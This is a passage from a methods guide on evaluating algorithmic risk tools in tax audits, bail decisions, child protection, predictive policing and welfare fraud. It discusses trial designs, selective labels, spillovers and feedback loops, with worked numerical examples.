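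The 2022 paper calls its results preliminary because the data on audit outcomes were incomplete. The researchers planned to replace them with more complete records that they were entering by hand. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists files of audit records with dates up to 31 May 2022 in their names, four months after the 2022 paper. More complete data therefore probably explain part of the change.

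They may not explain all of it. The last of those files is dated almost two years before the 2024 abstract of *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Brockmeyer), which still reported that both methods detected similar amounts. The researchers may have taken that long to process the records, or they may have changed how they measured evasion.

The later revision is harder to explain. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 89% in the version published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research and in an earlier abstract of the World Bank version. The World Bank later changed it to 47% under the same paper number, and neither abstract gives a reason.

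The gap in completed audits moved by only one point between these versions, so the researchers probably did not replace most of the data. A few large audits could explain the change in the gap in detected evasion. Suppose the audits inspectors chose detected 100 million in evasion and those the algorithm chose detected 11 million, which is 89% less. Adding one missing audit worth 42 million would bring the algorithm's total to 53 million, or 47% less. A change in the statistical method, such as the treatment of extreme values, could have a similar effect.

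The revision may also have come from checks of the code. In January 2026, Reyes Retana and Smith reported for the World Bank, in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, that they had reproduced every table and figure in the main paper. Their report covers a third submission, so the original researchers may have corrected an error in an earlier one, but this is a guess. 47% is the better figure to use because the review shows that the code produces the published results from the data, although it can't show that the data include every audit.

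The abstract does not say whether the algorithm's audits detected 47% less per planned audit or per audit that took place, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 60% of the inspectors' planned audits took place and 43% of the algorithm's. If the 47% is per planned audit, the algorithm's audits detected only 26% less per audit that took place. If it is per audit that took place, they detected 62% less per planned audit. With completion rates of 36% and 19%, missing audits alone would produce a gap of 47% per planned audit.

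### Firm size

The 2022 paper found that the firms inspectors chose had 50% to 80% higher revenue than those the algorithm chose. If evasion were the same share of revenue in both groups, and inspectors detected it equally well, they would find 33% to 44% less money per audit at the algorithm's firms. Firm size alone could therefore explain most of the gap reported in the current abstract. This calculation is rough because it combines two versions of the study and evasion may not grow in proportion to revenue.

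The inspectors' choice of larger firms isn't necessarily an unfair advantage, since an agency that wants revenue may be right to audit them. But it affects how to interpret the result, because the algorithm counted low declared turnover as a warning sign, which steered it towards firms where there was less money to find. A different formula could give more weight to size. Firm size does not explain why inspectors were less likely to start the algorithm's audits, though, since the difference remained among firms of similar size.

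### Less effort on cases that inspectors did not choose

Inspectors had reasons to neglect the algorithm's cases. They could tell which cases these were, and the experiment gave them no new pay or career incentive to work on them, although their superiors pressed them to put equal effort into both kinds of case. In the 2022 data, inspectors were especially reluctant to start the algorithm's cases when these were full audits, which take more work. Among the audits they did start, the algorithm's were five percentage points less likely to uncover evasion. According to the 2024 abstract, the algorithm's audits were also faster, which could be because inspectors gave up sooner or because smaller firms take less time.

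To make the work easier, the researchers gave inspectors extra information about a random sample of the desk audits, either a readable version of the firm's data or its three main risk indicators. According to the 2022 paper, this made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not increase the amount they detected. Low effort may therefore explain some of the missing audits better than it explains the lower yield. But inspectors who don't want to search thoroughly may also ignore extra information, so the test doesn't rule out low effort.

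Comparing the algorithm's audits with the random desk audits would be a better test of how well the algorithm ranks firms. Both groups had the "New methods" label, so inspectors had the same reason to neglect both, and the comparison would remove much of the label's effect. If the algorithm's firms had more evasion than the random firms but less than the inspectors' choices, the algorithm would rank firms better than chance, and either low effort or the inspectors' better judgement could explain why its results fell short of theirs. The 2022 paper discusses how the random firms differed from the others, but its account of audit outcomes concentrates on the algorithm and the inspectors.

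### Inspectors' knowledge and poor data

Bachas and colleagues attribute the 2025 result to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The 2022 results offer some support for this explanation. Audits selected by the algorithm were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors when the tax administration had information from third parties, such as customs records or government payments, and less likely when it had none. The administration had such information for only about 28% of taxpayers.

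An equal loss of effort on all the algorithm's cases does not easily explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the algorithm's results in both groups. The pattern fits the idea that inspectors know things about firms that leave few records, but it could also arise if low effort does most harm where data are scarce. An inspector can prove evasion with little effort when a customs record contradicts a tax return, but has to search for evidence when a firm has no such records.

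Another experiment in Senegal suggests that the tax administration could improve its data. In *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity*, Czajka, Sarr and Stein found that collecting information from large firms about their suppliers was a cost-efficient way to detect evasion and increase the returns to future audits. Better algorithms look less promising, since the 2025 abstract reports that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Such an estimate depends on audits that took place, so it is also subject to the selective labels problem.

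Poor data and inspectors' private knowledge probably both matter, and they are difficult to separate because that knowledge is most useful when the records are poor. The researchers could separate both from effort by having inspectors audit firms without telling them whether a colleague or the tool had chosen each one. If the inspectors' choices still produced more than the tool's, private knowledge would be a much stronger explanation.

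### Valuing property in Dakar

*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a study from Dakar, Senegal, seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers compared property values set by bureaucrats and by algorithms with benchmark values from assessors. They attribute the gaps in performance to the bureaucrats' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with owners, and call algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base.

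The two tasks are different, however. The tax-audit algorithm chose which firms to audit, and an inspector then had to find the evasion. The property study measured how accurately each method valued a property by comparing its valuations with a benchmark. That comparison does not depend on whether an officer accepts a case or how hard they search, so a reluctant inspector could not make the algorithm look worse.

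It also matters less whether officers know which method selected a case, because neither method selected cases. The equivalent risk is that assessors see one of the valuations before they set the benchmark and adjust their own figure towards it. An evaluator copying this design should hide both valuations from the assessors.

Knebelmann and colleagues also found that taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision. This finding is useful to an agency worried about public resistance, but it isn't evidence that an algorithm can find concealed income.

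### Who to randomise

The Boston and Senegal trials both gave each officer a mixture of cases selected by the tool and cases selected by officers. This makes good use of a small number of officers, because an officer's skill and strictness affect both kinds of case. But the two kinds compete for the officer's time, so the trials can't show what would happen if the agency replaced officers' choices altogether.

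To measure that, the agency can randomly assign some officers to work only from their own choices and others only from the tool's, then compare the two groups' total findings over several months. This design needs a larger trial because officers differ so much. Suppose 20 officers carry out 20 inspections each, and differences between officers account for a tenth of the variation in results. The 400 inspections provide only as much information about the average as 138 unrelated ones.

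A compromise is to have each officer alternate between the two lists and randomise which list comes first. The agency can then compare each officer's results on one list with the same officer's results on the other. Officers may save their favourite cases for the weeks when they can choose freely, so the agency should fix both lists before the trial starts.

If the tool and the officers select some of the same cases, the evaluator should count those cases for both or leave them out of both, because crediting them to only one would distort the comparison.

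### Whether inspection should be compulsory

If inspectors must visit every listed case, each case has a result, and the evaluator can compare the rankings without guessing about missing cases. The lists have to be short enough to finish. Boston's inspectors completed about a third of theirs, so they could in principle have finished a list a third as long, drawn at random from each method's choices.

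The agency may also want to know what officers would do if they were free to refuse, since they may have good reasons. They might know that a business has closed or that another agency visited last week. A trial can measure both:

1. Ask officers to mark which cases on the mixed list they would skip, and why.
2. Make a random sample of the skipped cases compulsory, and have a different officer check them.
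3. Compare the findings in skipped and accepted cases, separately for officers' choices and the tool's.

If the skipped cases are mostly compliant, the officers' refusals improve the tool's selection and the agency should let officers keep refusing cases. If they contain as many offences as the accepted ones, the refusals are discarding cases that the tool was right to select. A different officer should check the skipped cases, because the officer who skipped them has already predicted that there is nothing to find.

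Requiring officers to inspect a case doesn't mean they will inspect it thoroughly. An officer can finish in ten minutes and record nothing, which produces a false negative instead of a missing result if there was a problem to find. The evaluator therefore still needs records of how long each inspection took, as well as second checks.

### Which outcome counts

Which method performs better may depend on the outcome measured. In this invented example, officers and a tool each choose 100 firms for a tax audit.

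| | Officers' choices | Tool's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | 80 | 60 |
| Audits with a finding | 48 | 39 |
| Hit rate in completed audits | 60% | 65% |
| Findings per 100 planned audits | 48 | 39 |
| Evasion detected | $480,000 | $234,000 |
| Officer days | 800 | 300 |
| Evasion detected per officer day | $600 | $780 |

The tool's selections have a higher hit rate and yield more detected evasion per day, but the officers' selections yield more findings per planned audit and more detected evasion in total. If officers have spare days, the agency might collect more by having them audit further cases from the tool, but only if those cases are as good as the first 100 and officers are willing to audit them.

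To test whether the tool or the officers rank cases better, the best outcome to measure is the offence rate or the amount of evasion across all listed cases, with checks compulsory for every case. If the agency wants to know what it would gain in practice, it should compare total findings or revenue for the same number of officer days, including the time officers spend choosing cases. A food inspectorate would also want to weight violations by the harm they can cause, as Boston did.

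The agency should choose the main outcome before the trial starts. In their registration of the Senegal trial, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) asked which method was most effective at detecting non-compliance and increasing audit yield. These are two outcomes, and a method that picks large firms can do well on yield without doing well on detection. Publishing the number of cases listed, started, completed and found to contain an offence would let readers calculate the other measures.

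## Trials that randomise whether officers see the score

Most agencies would use a risk tool together with officers' judgement, with officers seeing the score and then deciding for themselves. Comparing the tool's choices with officers' choices does not measure what the score adds to those decisions. To measure that, an evaluator can compute the score for all cases, show it to officers for a random half of them, and compare decisions and outcomes between the halves.

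Both halves contain similar cases, so any difference beyond chance comes from showing the score. A human still makes every decision, so agencies can use this design where the law does not allow an algorithm to decide.

### A trial in a Wisconsin court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

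A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer cases into either group.

The published results cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial. The last row of the table comes from counts in a draft by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), who used a slightly updated version of the data.

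| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (up to $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge followed the recommendation more often after seeing it, but released almost exactly the same share of people on a signature bond. The score therefore seems to have changed who had to pay bail but not how many people did.

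### What the trial can measure exactly

These averages do not show whether the judge made better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of mistake. The judge makes a false negative by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and a false positive by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond.

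The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation avoids this selective labels problem when the comparison is between the judge's decisions with the score and without it.

In the researchers' notation, Z is 1 if the judge sees the score, D is 1 if the judge requires cash bail, and Y(0) is 1 if the person would commit a crime on a signature bond. Y(0) is a potential outcome, meaning what would happen under a particular decision, whether or not the judge makes it. Everyone with Y(0) = 0 either gets cash bail, which is a false positive, or a signature bond, which is a true negative. Therefore

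false positives + true negatives = share of people with Y(0) = 0

Randomisation makes the combined share of true negatives and false positives the same in both groups, apart from chance. If true negatives rise by one percentage point when the judge sees the score, false positives must fall by one point. The evaluator can calculate this change without knowing how common false positives are in either group.

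In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it. False positives therefore fell by about 0.7 points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the judge's total error rate fell by about 1.7 points.

The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this simple comparison is compatible with a large improvement or a moderate worsening. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each case and also found no significant change in the error rate.

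An agency may consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. If it considers unnecessary cash bail half as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime, the evaluator gives the change in false positives half the weight of the change in false negatives.

### The condition that the score works only through the decision

The calculation requires that showing the score affects the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. In symbols, Y(z, d), the outcome with display z and decision d, must be the same for both values of z. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because the arrestee does not know whether the judge has the score.

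This assumption is plausible in court. It would fail if the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result. It could also fail if the score affected a part of the decision that the analysis leaves out. Judges in Dane County could order monitoring or drug tests as well as bail. If seeing the score led the judge to order more monitoring, two people with the same bail decision might behave differently because the judge saw the score in only one of their cases.

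Imai and colleagues' original analysis was more detailed and needed stronger assumptions. It divided arrestees into "safe" cases, who would not commit a crime whatever the judge decided, "preventable" cases, who would commit one only if released, and "risky" cases, who would commit one either way. A useful score should make the judge stricter with preventable cases and more lenient with safe ones.

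If detention never causes a crime, randomisation can reveal the direction of these effects but not their size. To estimate the size, the researchers had to assume that their data contained everything relevant the judge knew. But the judge sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which were not in the data. The researchers' finding that the PSA may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men is therefore only suggestive.

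### Estimating how the tool would do alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the evaluator can only put bounds on how well the PSA would have done. Where the PSA and the judge agreed, their error rates are the same. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record. The uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. There were 89 of these among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score.

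Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds were informative enough to show that the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. The judge was clearly preferable if a false positive was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, the result was ambiguous.

Evaluators can use the same data to test any tool whose recommendations they can compute afterwards. The researchers tested Llama 3, a language model that newer ones now outperform, and it was also harsher than the judge.

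These results cover one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The results are weak evidence about how other judges would use the PSA.

### Child-protection teams with a risk model

In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022.

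Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions where it was available. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. But children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for them.

The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. The index result has a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 5% threshold. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them, and none of the six was significant at the 5% level by itself. However, the index result held up under several other ways of combining the outcomes.

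Two further results suggest that workers chose cases better when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when workers had the score, compared with 6% when workers did not. The investigators themselves were not shown the score, so they had little reason to search harder in one group than in the other.

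Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers to concentrate on what had changed, because it summarised the family's history. Workers who could see the score mentioned siblings, custody and recent events more often in their notes. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen which cases to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

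### Access in the morning but not the afternoon

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan had led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial. Because of a technical constraint, rather than random assignment, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

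Teams with access to the score followed up fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive type of assessment. The effects were modest and weakened after the first months, although more teams were consulting the score by then.

The comparison is much less reliable than a randomised one. Morning and afternoon teams had the same average risk score, but their reports came from somewhat different sources. After the launch, morning teams followed up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. That difference alone suggests that the score increased follow-up, but the main regressions suggest a decrease.

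To separate the tool's effect from existing differences between the sessions, the researchers would need to know how the sessions differed before the launch. Their paper describes its main method as difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between the sessions before and after the launch, but also says that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The fading is worth investigating in other agencies, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the tool caused it.

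| Study | How officers got access | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Even-numbered court cases | Later court attendance and crime |
| Grimon and Mills | Random by household, kept for repeat reports | Hospital records |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning meetings only, not random | Teams' decisions, repeat reports and removals |

### When the officer produces the outcome

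An inspection agency can reverse the court's calculation, because it learns the outcomes of the cases that officers do inspect. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases, and officers inspect 400 of them. Of the inspected cases, 100 involve offences in the half without the score and 120 in the half with it. Both halves started with about the same number of offences, so officers with the score left about 20 fewer offences uninspected. They also made 20 fewer visits to compliant businesses.

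The agency sees only the findings that officers record, and showing officers a score can change how they search and judge the same case, which violates the single-blinding condition.

Suppose officers record 60 findings in their 400 inspections without the score and 80 with it. At least three changes could explain the increase.

| | Offence rate in inspected cases | Detection rate | False-finding rate | Findings |
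|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 25% | 60% | 0% | 60 |
| Score shown: better choice of cases | 33% | 60% | 0% | 80 |
| Score shown: harder search | 25% | 80% | 0% | 80 |
| Score shown: stricter judgement | 25% | 60% | 6.7% | 80 |

When officers searched harder or judged more strictly, they chose cases no better than before, and the 20 extra findings in the last row are all false. An evaluator who applied the court's formula to these findings would still conclude in every row that officers had chosen better cases.

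If the agency only wants to know whether showing the score leads to more findings, the trial is valid without single-blinding. But the agency can't tell from it whether the extra findings are real or where they came from.

### A second examiner or a fixed protocol

One solution is to have different officers choose the cases and inspect them. The first officer chooses which cases to inspect, seeing the score in only one half of the trial. A second officer then inspects those cases without knowing their scores or which half they belong to. If the inspecting officers detect 60% of offences in both halves and record no false findings, a difference in findings can only come from the choice of cases.

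Grimon and Mills's trial worked much like this, since the workers who chose the cases had the score and the investigators did not. Grimon and Mills say an investigator could in theory have seen the score in the team's notes or sat in on the meeting, although they heard of no investigator doing so.

A score may also help an officer search, and splitting the work hides that benefit. To measure it, the agency can have the first officer do the whole inspection and a second, blinded examiner re-check a random sample from each half of the trial. Suppose the second examiner confirms 40 offences in each sample. If the first officers had found 32 of the 40 with the score and 24 of the 40 without it, their detection rates were 80% and 60%. The second examiner should also review the first officers' other findings, to see whether the score led to more false ones.

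This takes a lot of re-checking. With 40 confirmed offences in each sample, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. Doubling the samples would reduce the margin only to about 14 points.

A fixed search protocol is cheaper and limits how much the score can affect the search. The score can still affect how officers judge what they find, so another officer who hasn't seen it should decide from the evidence whether there was an offence. The protocol also stops officers from using the score to search more effectively, so the trial won't measure any benefit from doing so.

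Sometimes an agency can use an outcome that its officers do not produce, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital records. A food inspectorate might use confirmed cases of food poisoning. These cases are rare and have many causes, so a trial that used them would probably need far more restaurants than one based on inspection findings.

### Spillovers between cases

The comparison also assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect other cases, which is doubtful when the same officer has to divide their time between cases with the score shown and cases with it hidden.

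Suppose officers can make 200 inspections a month and would record 50 findings without the tool, 25 in each half of their cases. When they see scores for one half, they make 130 inspections there and record 40 findings. They make only 70 inspections in the other half and record 17 findings. The total rises only from 50 to 57, but comparing the two halves makes the score appear to more than double the number of findings.

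Setting the same number of inspections for each half would prevent this, although officers might still save their best effort for the cases with scores. Grimon and Mills looked for crowding out by checking whether children without a displayed score did worse on days when teams saw scores for many other children. They found no significant sign of it, but their confidence intervals were wide. An agency could test for it more directly by showing scores in 20% of cases on some days and 80% on others, choosing the days at random.

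Imai and colleagues restricted their analysis to each person's first arrest, so nobody appeared in both groups. But the same judge handled cases with and without scores, and could have used what they learned from the scores when deciding cases without them. The researchers report a check that supports their assumption that cases did not influence each other.

### Officers who learn from the score

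A useful tool looks worse over time if officers learn from its scores. They may notice, for example, that businesses with several recent changes of owner score high, and start to look for this in cases where the score is hidden. Results then improve in both halves of the trial, and the difference between them shrinks.

This could explain the fading effect in Haim and Vaithianathan's study. Staff signed up for meetings to suit their own schedules, so they could attend in the morning one day and the afternoon another. The researchers think such learning was unlikely because workers saw the tool too rarely. They suggest that workers may have absorbed the tool's predictions or begun to ignore them, or that the tool may have become less accurate.

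The evaluator can tell whether officers are learning from the score or losing interest in it by comparing their decisions with the score over time, separately for cases where it is shown and cases where it is hidden. Decisions will move towards the score's recommendations in the hidden cases if officers are learning, and away from them in the shown cases if they are losing interest. The agency needs to store the score for every case, including those where it is hidden, to make this comparison.

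Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm in the first three quarters of their trial and none in the last. They suspect the last group had too little time to appear in the hospital records, which ended soon after the trial did. Their estimates for each quarter are imprecise, so they can't rule out learning.

### Randomising cases or officers

An agency can avoid most spillovers by randomising officers, so that some always see the score and others never do. As in trials that compare officers' lists with the tool's, this makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 40 officers inspect 100 cases each, about 20% of inspections produce a finding, and officers' own hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference in hit rates would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points if the agency randomised cases within each officer's workload, and about 5.5 points if it randomised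 officers. Adding more cases per officer could not reduce the second margin below about 5 points.

Randomising officers is also difficult when they work in changing teams. In Grimon and Mills's trial, about 170 workers rotated through the meetings, so randomising by worker would often have put people who could see the score in the same meeting as people who couldn't.

If the same business or family can come up repeatedly, the agency should randomise it once and keep the result. With a new 50% draw each time, a family reported three times would have an 87.5% chance of having its score shown at least once, and soon few repeat cases would never have had a score shown. Grimon and Mills avoided this by randomising households. They contrast this with an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomised by team and day, so families who returned were randomised again. Keeping the assignment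 is not always simple. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score became available for 80 children in the control group after their families changed.

Randomising cases or businesses is usually better if officers have a fixed set of inspections and similar time for each. If officers can move effort between cases, or could easily learn the tool's rules, randomising officers is safer, despite the larger margin of error.

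A large agency can randomise both officers and cases. It randomly assigns some officers never to see scores, and the others see them in a random half of their cases. Suppose all officers make the same number of inspections in each half, and the hit rate is 15% for officers who never see scores. For the others, it is 17% in cases with the score hidden and 19% in cases with it shown. The full gain is 4 points, from 15% to 19%. Comparing only the second group's cases would suggest a gain of 2 points, because those officers also improved in the cases where they could not see the score. If their hit rate in the hidden cases were 13% instead, the scores would probably have drawn effort away from those cases.

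## Keeping the measurement valid once the tool is in use

A trial measures a tool's accuracy over a few months, but agencies then use the tool for years, and many retrain it on their officers' later records. Each new version is trained on the results of checks that the previous version helped to select, so distortions in the officers' records can build up.

Suppose 20% of bars and 20% of cafés are committing offences, and officers detect 60% of offences in both. They check half of the bars but a fifth of the cafés. They are also stricter with bars, recording an offence at 10% of the compliant bars they check and at none of the compliant cafés. Their hit rates are therefore 20% for bars and 12% for cafés. If the agency counts unchecked businesses as compliant when it retrains the tool, 10% of all bars and 2.4% of all cafés will have a recorded offence, so the tool will rate bars as about four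 times as risky. Leaving out the unchecked businesses reduces the gap to 1.7 times, and the remaining gap comes entirely from officers' strictness. The retrained tool will still direct more checks to bars.

### Two districts with the same offence rate

Research on this feedback has concentrated on predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can decide where to patrol. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of one such program, PredPol, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the model and build on its data. It works roughly as follows:

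1. PredPol learns from past police records. It treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area for a while.
2. The simulation sends police to the areas with the highest predicted rates.
3. Police discover drug crime there. The researchers estimated how much there was to find from public health data on drug use.
4. The new discoveries go into the records, and PredPol makes its next predictions.

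The predictions moved further and further from the estimated drug use, and in the simulation police kept being sent back to the same neighbourhoods. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes these neighbourhoods as predominantly Black. The result shows how feedback could arise, but not that it happened in Oakland.

Suppose police visit two districts, one in the north and one in the south, and find an offence on 20% of their visits to each. The records start with 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south, perhaps because police used to patrol the north more. Police make 100 visits a month and add the offences they find to the records.

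| Month | Records (north / south), visits in proportion to records | North's share | Records (north / south), all visits to the top district | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 72 / 48 | 60% | 80 / 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 84 / 56 | 60% | 100 / 40 | 71% |
| 3 | 96 / 64 | 60% | 120 / 40 | 75% |

If police divide their visits in proportion to the records, the north gets 60 visits and produces 12 findings, while the south gets 40 visits and produces 8. The north then accounts for 60% of the new findings, which seems to confirm that 60% of crime is there. If police go only to the district with more records, the gap in records widens every month. An agency that checks only its highest-scoring cases follows the second policy.

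The table leaves out chance. Ensign and colleagues include it by modelling the records as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide which district to visit. They put the ball back, and if they find a crime, they add another of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of each colour is random, because a few chance finds early on lead to more visits to the same district. The share also depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

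When the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate, but this can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal records and we ignore chance, the lower-crime district's records have to grow about 58-fold before the other district gets even 60% of the patrols. The drift is faster if the software stops using old records, as PredPol does.

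Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback, because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. In a test with two Oakland districts, the correct share of patrols for the first was 56.7%. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, it eventually assigned every patrol to that district. With reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%, which is much closer to the correct share. This assumes that people report crime equally well everywhere. Such reports help tax authorities less, because few people witness a false deduction.

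### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the findings before entering the rest into the software. An agency that makes 60% of its visits to the north discards 60% of the findings from the north and 40% of those from the south. In the example, this leaves 4.8 of the 12 findings in the north and 4.8 of the 8 in the south, which correctly indicates equal crime. The old records still count, so the north's share falls gradually, to about 55% after a year. An agency can get the same effect without losing data by reweighting the findings, as it would in a test on past cases.

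In simulations with PredPol, the corrected predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right split. Like reweighting, the correction can't help if police never visit a district.

The correction also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise. If the two districts have equal offence rates but officers detect 80% of offences in the north and 40% in the south, the corrected records will settle at two-thirds of offences in the north and one-third in the south. The method removes the effect of where officers looked, but not of how well they searched or how strictly they judged, so the agency still needs second checks to estimate detection rates.

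### Caseworkers' notes in Rotterdam's welfare model

Risk tools can also use officers' judgements as inputs. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model first built by the consultancy Accenture to score the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on their risk of breaking benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reconstructed the model from the model file, code and training data.

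Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as of a person's appearance or whether they would find a job in the city. A hypothetical migrant with poor Dutch rose 3,290 places in the ranking if a caseworker doubted his job prospects. The model also converted a general comments field to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed into a risk score.

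Notes of this kind can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20% of recipients have broken a rule, whether or not their file contains a negative note. If investigators read the note and search harder, they might detect 80% of violations among people with a note and 40% among the rest. The model will learn that a note doubles the risk, and a test on the same records will appear to confirm this. An evaluator would have to hide the notes as well as the score, at least for a random sample of cases, because investigators who see only the note can still search harder.

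The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. It had picked them at random, from anonymous tips, or through checks on whole categories of people, such as all men in one postcode. Only 52 were under 27, but a sample that matched the city's welfare population would have included about 880. Yet being young raised scores more than any other characteristic in the journalists' tests. The label for rule-breaking also covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes.

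According to Lighthouse Reports' explanation of its methods, Rotterdam found in its own evaluation that the model was 50% better than random selection at predicting violations, a lift of 1.5. If the city tested the model on data like the training data, where half the people had broken the rules, even a perfect model could not have had a lift above 2. But the model also did only slightly better than chance on a measure without this limit, which compares the share of violators the model flags with the share of compliant people it flags.

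The journalists found that the model gave higher scores to parents, women, young people and people with poor Dutch. They could not test whether these groups broke the rules more often, because the city declined to release investigation results by group. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own assessments showed bias it could not remove.

### Reserving some checks for learning

An agency can limit feedback by reserving some checks for cases that the tool would not have picked. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) uses "exploitation" for checking the most suspicious cases and "exploration" for checking those expected to be most useful for training the model.

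*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In its simulations, a model updated with the results of those investigations could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. The paper proposes choosing claims at random in proportion to their scores, so that a claim with a predicted risk of 20% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a risk of 2%. With this method, the model appeared to learn the right pattern.

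They also prove that the insurer can update such a model in the usual way, without reweighting, if selection depends only on information the model has. That condition fails if investigators choose claims on a hunch that nobody records. The proof also assumes that the model has the right mathematical form and that an investigation reveals whether there was fraud.

#### US tax audits

The IRS builds one of its main risk scores, the Discriminant Function, only from its random research audits, which protects the score from feedback. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could both collect revenue and estimate how much tax people underreport.

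The researchers used research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were all known, and treated these as the whole population. In each simulated year, a method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns and was given the results for only those returns, one year later. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted underreporting, picks groups with higher predictions more often, and then draws a return at random from the chosen group. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the agency can weight the results to get an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

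| Method | Underreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| 10% random, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
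| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |

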